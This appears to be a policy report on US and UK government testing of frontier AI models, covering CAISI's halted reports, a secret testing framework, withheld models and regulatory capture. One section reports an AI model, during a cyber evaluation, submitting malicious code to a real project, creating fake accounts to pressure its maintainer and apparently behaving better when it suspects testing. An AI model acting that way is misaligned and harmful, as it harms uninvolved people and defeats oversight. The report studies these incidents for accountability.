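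The two American models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The reports on Chinese models before June covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, several other DeepSeek models, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated in November 2025. Reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came later.

By May 2026, the US body had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five reports, or about one report for every eight evaluations. The share of evaluations made public could be somewhat higher, because the first DeepSeek report covered more than one model and NIST has not explained how it counts evaluations.

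One innocent explanation for the emphasis on China is that most of these Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without needing anything from its developer, Z.ai, and therefore had no confidentiality terms to respect. American developers, by contrast, lend CAISI unreleased models. But this difference does not explain why no similar reports followed the two from 2024, which also covered models that OpenAI and Anthropic had lent before release.

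Funding might partly explain how much the testers publish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much, with more than three times the staff. A small team may prefer testing the next model to writing up the last one. Still, writing a short summary takes little work compared with running the test.

The reports on Chinese models have included some results for American ones, for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the three American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do.

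These comparisons are useful, but they are meant to show how far behind China is. They show that American models block dangerous biology questions more often than GLM-5.2 does, but leave out what CAISI's experts found when they spent weeks trying to break an American model.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, lists Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among those who gave the instruction. The instruction came as concern grew that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its results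 within the government. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The pause was not complete. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and NIST has since listed two more reports on Chinese models and a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story about the body's staff reporting to the White House, therefore overstated the pause in reporting that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". The missing reports are those on new American models. CAISI had not published one since December 2024, so the June instruction prevented possible future reports more than it ended an existing practice.

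It did draw an objection from Congress. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal American technology, but he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had used its reports to warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

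The government had also become less open about the agreements themselves. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

### A framework that only participants may read

A White House official confirmed to reporters that the voluntary framework required by the executive order was ready by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would show the details only to companies taking part, which would leave other developers, researchers and allied governments to guess what the framework contains.

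People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) lists these:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models.
- During the review of up to 30 days, the models stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
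- Officials from several parts of government take part in the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release.

The last of these would make the tests more informative. The logs would help too, because they would show who had opened the model after a leak, so the developer would have less reason to hold back for fear of careless officials. The public knows about these provisions only from anonymous sources, which is odd because the provisions are sensible.

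In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy also favours the companies that were invited, because a smaller developer that cannot see the thresholds has trouble judging whether its next model will cross them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

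### The lawsuit and the 60 pages

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains that the organisation acted because the executive branch was helping decide which companies could release products and which customers got them early, with no statutory basis and almost no public detail. Protect Democracy also argued that the public should not simply trust this administration to act in good faith, because it had previously retaliated against AI companies.

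In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. Despite this agreement, the government refused on 30 October to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

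The refusal came with an index of what the government was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes:

| Records withheld | Pages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

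The index is itself a small disclosure, because it shows that the government was clearing partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework that was supposed to set the rules for clearing them. It lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

### How good is the case for secrecy?

The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This argument is quite convincing for the 28 messages, which make up most of the withheld pages. The partners receive powerful models before anyone else, so a list of partners would show foreign hackers where to steal one. The government also said that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. A developer that expected officials to publish its customers' names would probably stop supplying those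 lists.

Some secrecy is also justified for the cyber thresholds and test questions. A developer that knew the exact threshold could, for example, tune a model to score just below it. The argument from bank supervision that secrecy encourages candour is stronger here, because AI developers can choose what to hand over. But outsiders cannot check whether secrecy actually makes developers more candid.

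The case for secrecy is weaker for the seven-page framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the executive order required secrecy for the benchmarks and the threshold but did not classify the framework in the same way. One of the legal exemptions the government relies on protects classified information, so officials presumably classified at least part of the document themselves. Yet publishing some of its terms would hardly be dangerous. The order already disclosed that access lasts up to 30 days. The government could also publish what happens when a developer refuses access, and black out the thresholds.

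The argument also doesn't justify withholding every result about an American model. CAISI published Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score less than six weeks after news of the order to stop, though concern about Mythos was reportedly one reason for that order. UK AISI has publicly reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Readers learn from this that the model is dangerous, but not how to carry out the attack.

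### A test report beside the developer's account

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 makes an unusually direct comparison possible, because on each subject it prints the developer's claims next to its own results.

| Subject | What CAISI found | What Z.ai reported |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Well below Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test | Roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Cyber abilities | Similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | No results |
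| Resistance to hijacking | No publicly known attack worked, but CAISI's own attacks broke it sooner than American closed models | No results |
| Safeguards against misuse | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to build exploits in ten practical tasks | No results |

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on two science and mathematics tests while checking that it had set the model up correctly, so the company does not appear to have invented its figures. The coding claims differ partly because the two sides used different tests. CAISI wrote its own and kept it private, so the answers could not have been in GLM-5.2's training data. Z.ai's summary would have misled readers mainly through what the company chose to measure and leave out, which is what the theory of disclosure predicts when others can check a company's numbers.

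Z.ai has no published access agreement with CAISI, so its case shows how a developer reports when it has no relationship to protect. OpenAI has a long relationship with UK AISI, and its record is mixed. OpenAI published a favourable system card for GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI's less favourable report on the model's simulated attacks came out 25 days later.

OpenAI disclosed the repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, while the institute's blog has no post devoted to that model. A developer's system card can therefore contain worse results than the tester has published. Transformer noted that the GPT-5.6 card and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or it may not have wanted the companies to mention what it found.

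### Two accounts of the July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Anthropic both published bad news after a cyber evaluation went wrong in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI reported that no harm resulted. It first released an incident report, then on 23 October published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why the model behaved as it did.

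UK AISI then reran the scenario with variations. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm probably doesn't explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be because they behave better when they think they are being tested.

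Anthropic published its own study in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. It called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", much harsher language than companies normally use about their products. Anthropic also reported that the model had internet access during the test and that its cyber safeguards were off. Those conditions matter to anyone judging the risk from the product customers use, and they also make the testers partly responsible for the incident.

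The institute and Anthropic could not easily have kept the incident quiet, because an outsider who owed nothing to either of them could see the malicious code and the fake accounts. In the model of repeated rounds, the detection probability was close to 1, so even a developer that cared little about honesty would have expected the story to come out.

The replays are better evidence of candour, because no outsider would have known about them if UK AISI had kept the results to itself. The results made both parties look worse. They showed that Anthropic's model would attack someone it had been told was real, which also made the institute's decision to give the model internet access look more serious. The two published accounts together also give readers a fuller picture than either party had an interest in giving alone, since Anthropic had a reason to mention the missing safeguards and the institute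 had a reason to examine the model's motives.

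## What happens when a model is withheld from the testers?

A developer that fears an unwelcome finding can decline to submit its model. The theory of repeated games predicts that a developer will keep submitting models only while the relationship is worth more to it than refusing. The few publicly known refusals and delays since 2023 provide some evidence about this prediction.

### The promises made at Bletchley

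At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the leading developers backed Rishi Sunak's plan for government testing before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet allowed it. OpenAI and Meta had not given the British institute early access to the new models they were about to launch, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without a pre-release test. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release testing.

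Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to do, and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy testers in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

The companies suffered little from the delay beyond an embarrassing news story. Nobody had agreed how many days of access the institute would get or for which models, so it was hard to say what promise the companies had broken. Seven months later the British and American institutes published their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The press coverage may have helped bring this about, but the American agreements of August 2024 probably helped too, and the British institute had been less than six months old when Politico's story appeared.

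### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, went through rigorous checks by UK AISI and others. The reply did not make clear whether UK AISI had received the model before the public did.

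The Seoul commitments asked developers to explain how governments were involved in assessing their models, if at all. A developer could therefore keep the commitments without giving governments a model to test before release, as long as it was open about that. The word "experimental" caused another problem, because if a version that anyone can use does not count as a release, the developer can decide when the period for testing "before release" ends.

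### The export ban of June 2026

The most expensive interruption of 2026 came from outside the access agreements. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, introduced one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and passed questions on some sensitive topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic was deploying it "in collaboration with the US government".

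Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they were back by 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic was without its best product for more than two weeks, whereas it would not have lost a day of sales if UK AISI had refused to test its next model.

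Based on the public evidence, the ban resulted from the Amazon researchers' report, not from anything Anthropic disclosed in government testing. But CAISI does not publish reports on new American models, so outsiders cannot rule out that its earlier results had already worried officials.

Developers could draw two opposite lessons from this. One is to show the testers everything early, because a developer can repair a flaw that testers find in private, while the same flaw found by someone else after launch can take the product off the market. The other is to tell CAISI as little as possible, because it belonged to the department that issued the ban.

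The model of repeated rounds can be used to estimate roughly which lesson should prevail. Suppose the government bans an AI model whenever it discovers a concealed fault, and sometimes when the developer reports one. With a detection probability of 0.5 and the other values used earlier, the threat of a ban encourages honesty only if fewer than about 26% of honest reports lead to one. For a fault with a detection probability of 0.1, the limit is about 8%. A harsher ban does not change these limits, because it makes reporting and concealment more dangerous in the same proportion.

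No published case shows a developer's own report to CAISI leading to a ban. After the ban, Anthropic promised the government more early access, which fits the first lesson. But that promise may just have been a condition for getting its models back on sale.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026. According to Anthropic, UK AISI had tested the company's previous release, Opus 5, on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to break into. The institute did not receive Mythos 5.1. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, though according to Politico, Claude 3 also went untested in 2024.

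OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to the institute that same week, although it rated the model's cyber abilities "critical". So a model's danger alone cannot explain why one company shared its model and the other did not.

Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and about a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it. The newspaper's sources said the decision caused concern inside the institute and among ministers' officials. In public, the Cabinet Office mentioned only continuing close collaboration with Anthropic. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, who acknowledged the missing model but stressed the institute's "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers".

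The institute could not make up for the loss by testing Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1's safeguards pass flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so on cyber tasks it performs almost exactly like that older model. Testers with an ordinary account would mostly have measured Opus 4.8. The unguarded model was much more capable. In Anthropic's test of turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

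Other outsiders did examine the new release. The research group METR tested its ability to speed up AI research, and private companies attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is useful evidence, but Trajectory Labs worked under contract to Anthropic, so it would be an awkward replacement for a government tester, however good its work.

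The refusal brought Anthropic some bad press. OpenAI cooperated and arguably fared worse, because UK AISI then published an unfavourable report on Astra's simulated attacks. The institute had no pre-release findings on Mythos 5.1 to publish, so readers had to rely on tests by Anthropic and the outsiders it chose. If testing is to encourage disclosure, refusing access should harm a developer more than an unfavourable report does, and in September 2026 it probably did not.

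### Why did Anthropic hold the model back?

One possible explanation is the summer's cyber incident. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls, according to eWeek. It also raised its published estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing such incidents as the reason.

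A company that had just learned this might reasonably delay another test by the same institute. The company might also have resented the institute for publishing the incident, but there is no public evidence of this, and the two organisations released their studies of it together in October.

A second explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. A senior official told Politico that the request was meant to ensure American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners.

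Politico's sources for the request were that official and one person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because of the American instruction, which is the most likely explanation. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, and Politico found that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. Anthropic also had good reason not to defy the US government after losing its best models for weeks in June.

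Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI tested it. The senior official called the request "our policy with every new frontier model", but UK AISI tested Astra before its release. The policy and the British test would be compatible if American testers finished with Astra first, but nobody has published the dates that would show whether they did.

### When going first means going alone

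When a developer has a launch date, a rule that American officials test first can prevent British testers from examining a model before launch, even though the White House did not ask the companies to exclude them permanently. Suppose a developer sets aside 30 days for government tests. If American officials use 20 of them, UK AISI has 10 left, too few for its most thorough tests. If American officials use all 30, UK AISI can begin only after the launch.

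The US government's stated reason for testing first is sensible up to a point. If a model can find flaws in software the government uses, officials will want to fix that software before more people get the model. Britain has the same reason to want early access, but the two governments can both be first only if they test together, as they did in 2024.

The lost time matters more because developers release models so often. On 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1's system card, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly inferred from Politico's report that UK AISI had not received these models either, but neither company replied when asked to confirm this.

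### The request withdrawn

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Developers could again give UK AISI early access without conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. Butcher, also relying on the Telegraph, attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and wrote that the restored access included Google DeepMind.

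Anthropic's next major release shows that access resumed in some form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. The models' system card has a section on UK AISI testing, which Mowshowitz (2026) listed two days later in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The institute therefore almost certainly had the model before its release. The section is in the card's chapter on alignment, so it does not establish that UK AISI also got the unguarded model for cyber tests. The table shows the sequence.

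| Model | Released in 2026 | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Tested, including in July after the launch |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | Tested on cyber ranges |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September | Not submitted before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not submitted; companies did not confirm |
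| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Tested, almost certainly before release |

### A third player

The simple theory of disclosure has two players, a developer and a testing body. If the developer refuses access, the testers can infer that it preferred to refuse, and a threat to end the relationship might change its mind. Neither the inference nor the threat works when another government is giving the developer instructions.

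Anthropic may have been willing to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. If it withheld the model because the US government asked it to, the British testers could not infer anything about its honesty from the refusal, and punishing the company would have been unfair. It would also have been useless, because UK AISI could threaten only to stop testing Anthropic's models, while the US government had shown in June that it could stop Anthropic from selling a model anywhere.

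A government instruction to withhold a model also gives a developer an excuse, because a company that would rather skip a round of testing can let everyone assume that officials told it to. The testers then see the refusal but not its cause, which is the same kind of problem that the cartel in Green and Porter's model faced. The companies' silence about the American request made the cause harder to determine.

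Britain responded by lobbying the White House, so UK AISI's access came to depend on diplomacy as well as on its relationship with developers. Its testers could keep Anthropic's complete trust and still lose access to the company's next model because of a trade dispute, or because a report on an American model annoyed someone in Washington. Developers have less reason to invest in a relationship that can stop this way, which corresponds to a lower discount factor in the repeated-game model.

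Testing by a second government can also make concealment harder. If two testing bodies each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden fault and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 75%. Excluding one brings the chance back to 50%. The public may lose more than that if the excluded body is UK AISI, which publishes more about American models than CAISI does.

### How much did publicity achieve?

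UK AISI had no formal sanction in any of these cases, and could not have had one without a law compelling access. Publicity had some of the effect of a sanction. The White House request ended 17 days after Politico revealed it. Developers moved towards giving more access within months of the April 2024 reports and the August 2025 open letter, and Google DeepMind signed its research memorandum with the institute in December 2025.

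The timing suggests that publicity played a part, but there were other causes each time. In October 2026, The Telegraph credited private lobbying, and British ministers would have had reason to lobby even without press coverage. Publicity may have made the issue more urgent for them, since the press was reporting that Britain had lost access to the models its institute was set up to test.

Publicity also depends on someone talking to reporters. The Financial Times learned of the concern about Mythos 5.1 from people familiar with the matter, and Bloomberg got its confirmation from a British official. Mythos was famous enough for reporters to ask about it. Less prominent models attract fewer questions, so a developer that skips a test of one may face no consequences.

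## Do the AI testing bodies show signs of capture?

UK AISI and its American counterpart both rely on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, which leaves them open to capture. They have been captured only if the industry has also caused them to shift towards its interests.

### Access and budgets

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) graded UK AISI on six standards drawn from political theory. Rost rated its accountability "adequate", because it publishes evaluations and answers to a parliamentary committee, but rated its power to correct a dangerous system "failing", the lowest grade. No law created the institute, developers can stop cooperating at any time, and nobody has to tell Parliament when they do. Rost acknowledges that these grades are one analyst's judgements. But in September 2026 the public learned from a newspaper rather than from the institute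 that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. The American body also depends on voluntary access.

It also has far less money. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. That comparison and Transformer's both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The FDA's fees for two new drug applications came to about $8.6 million in 2025. A tester with so little money has more reason to accept a developer's own studies, or staff on loan, instead of doing the work itself.

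Both bodies get their budgets from government, though, so a developer cannot threaten their funding directly, as the drug industry might threaten the FDA's when its fee law expires. Governments can cut those budgets. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that job cuts were expected at NIST, the US body's parent agency. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the cuts would save very little money and do immense harm to national security.

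### Britain's agreements with the companies it tests

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed UK AISI, signed partnerships with three developers. Each combines government business with safety research:

- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February, covers AI tools to help citizens find government information and services. It also continues Anthropic's research with UK AISI.
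- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, covers possible uses of AI in justice, defence and education. OpenAI may help build computing infrastructure and start a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI.
- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December, includes a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Google's Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. It also promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models.

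None of them is legally binding. Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum with UK AISI on the day the third was published. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes this memorandum as part of the company's broader collaboration with the government.

The government also wants these companies to invest. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was expected to expand its London office and look for places to invest in AI infrastructure. When DSIT (2025) announced the Google DeepMind partnership, it publicised more than £24 billion of private technology investment that a trade pact with the United States had helped secure in one month.

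A minister who plans to put a company's model into schools will not welcome a report on that model's faults from their own department. UK AISI has little formal protection from such a minister. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) names two parts of the department that are functionally independent, and the institute is not one of them. The department's Sovereign AI unit arranged the Anthropic partnership, according to Computer Weekly. The unit's funding of up to £500 million is for British companies and does not make the government a shareholder in OpenAI or Anthropic.

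Ministers can now also boast about access. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" to have Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Losing access would therefore embarrass the government as well as the testers.

Business ties could also make developers more honest. In the model of repeated rounds, the highest cost at which a developer is still better off being honest rises in proportion to *b*, the value of the relationship to the developer. If government contracts doubled *b*, this limit would rise from 2.37 to 4.74 in the main example. But this works only if a developer caught hiding something would lose the contracts too, and none of the three memoranda provides for that. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government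 work. That is proper procurement practice, but it also means the testers cannot easily threaten to withhold contracts.

### The American government as customer and opponent

The US government's relations with developers are less friendly. Early in 2026, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over how the military could use the company's models in classified work. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that lawsuits and new deals with other frontier developers followed, and that the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

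Other agencies still wanted Anthropic's products. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, noted a report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations. The NSA was reportedly a customer of one of the companies affected by Executive Order 14409, and the agency's director now decides which models the order covers.

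Industry influence in Washington may largely bypass the testers, because a company that can reach a cabinet member has little need to win over an evaluator at CAISI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon worried about the safety of Anthropic's models in June, its contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

### People who move between testers and developers

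Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that make them, and both bodies have hired from those companies. Paul Christiano, who once led a research team at OpenAI, became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI.

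People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic the same year. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded UK AISI, took advisory posts at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

Kelly's move is the kind that worries theorists of capture, because later testers can see which company hired the director who signed its first agreement. But there is no public sign that she was lenient. Under her, the institute reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. These few cases also don't show how common such moves are. A proper study would need a full list of people who left and the test results they worked on.

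Testers who used to work for an AI developer may have a financial interest in it as well as knowledge of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, and proposes that individual auditors have no direct financial stake in a company they assess. A tester who owned shares in a former employer would lose money if a bad report lowered the share price, even if the tester had no hope of returning to the company.

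The case for hiring from developers is that governments have few alternatives. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, one of whom compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s and saw few credible leaders who had no ties to the industry and would not seek a job there after government. A ban on hiring from developers would make the testers formally more independent, but they would rely more on the developers to explain what they saw in testing.

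A related dispute concerns who pays for outside experts in government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined the influence of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, held a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $500 million before he transferred it to his charity. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that he served under a law Congress had passed to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had used it too. The dispute is about White House policy, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the testing bodies are captured.

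### What the testers published and stopped studying

UK AISI's public conduct mostly suggests that it has not been captured. Its reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 were unwelcome to OpenAI and Anthropic. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it also warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's danger in cyber operations. A tester serving the developers would have had little reason to publish this warning, because it makes low risk scores less reassuring and good tests more expensive.

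The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind, since UK AISI's blog has not named a Google model it tested. Google DeepMind promised priority access, so the lack of a named public report might reflect a private bargain. It might also reflect unremarkable results, or confidentiality terms, which would not show how strict the testers were in private. Only the test records could show which explanation is correct.

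The most suspicious change to UK AISI's remit came in February 2025, when the government renamed the institute and dropped bias and discrimination from its work on the same day it announced the Anthropic partnership. Meyer (2025) reported both in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Rost considers this part of a second shift in the institute's mandate within 15 months, and attributes the changes to politicians rather than technical staff.

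Computer Weekly reported that Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. No public document shows that Anthropic or another developer asked for the narrower remit. The institute also kept the tests most likely to embarrass a frontier developer, including tests of safeguards, cyber abilities and loss of control. The timing alone therefore does not show capture, though people who wanted a public body to study discrimination by AI lost one.

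The American body's remit changed more openly in industry's favour. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. An organisation asked both to help an industry and to find its faults has a conflict of interest from the start. But elected politicians announced this as policy, and it counts as capture only if the industry brought it about.

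It is harder to judge how CAISI treats American developers. The center found serious flaws in their systems in 2025, but without public reports on their newer models, outsiders cannot check whether its private reports have become less critical or compare drafts with final versions.

### Why would OpenAI want a stronger tester?

OpenAI has publicly asked the government to strengthen CAISI. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can match its expertise and access to secret information. Lehane wanted CAISI to provide lasting capacity for this work. By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers for more CAISI funding, according to ABC News.

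On its face this is evidence against capture, because a developer that feared scrutiny would prefer a tester with $10 million a year to one with $80 million. More capable testers would also help OpenAI find flaws before attackers do.

The less flattering reading is that OpenAI prefers one familiar federal tester to many state regulators. Lehane warned against "mission creep" in the states and wanted them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Banks have also preferred particular supervisors, as when Countrywide changed agencies. However, Lehane also supported independent audits and incident reporting, and praised laws in California, New York and Illinois that require some of these measures. A company that only wanted to avoid state regulation would not concede this much.

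The request for a larger budget is consistent with either motive, so on its own it is weak evidence for either one. OpenAI's position on CAISI's powers would be better evidence, but Lehane does not specify in his essay whether CAISI should be able to demand a model, publish a finding over the developer's objection or stop a release.

### Who controls the American testers?

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI and replaced him within days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. A department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

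If that report is right, the government treated a link to a developer as disqualifying, whereas a captured government would do the opposite. The disqualification could still have damaged the body by leading technical staff to believe that a past employer's quarrel with the president could end their careers.

Chris Fall, the replacement, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but in its April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, the department had simply called him the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

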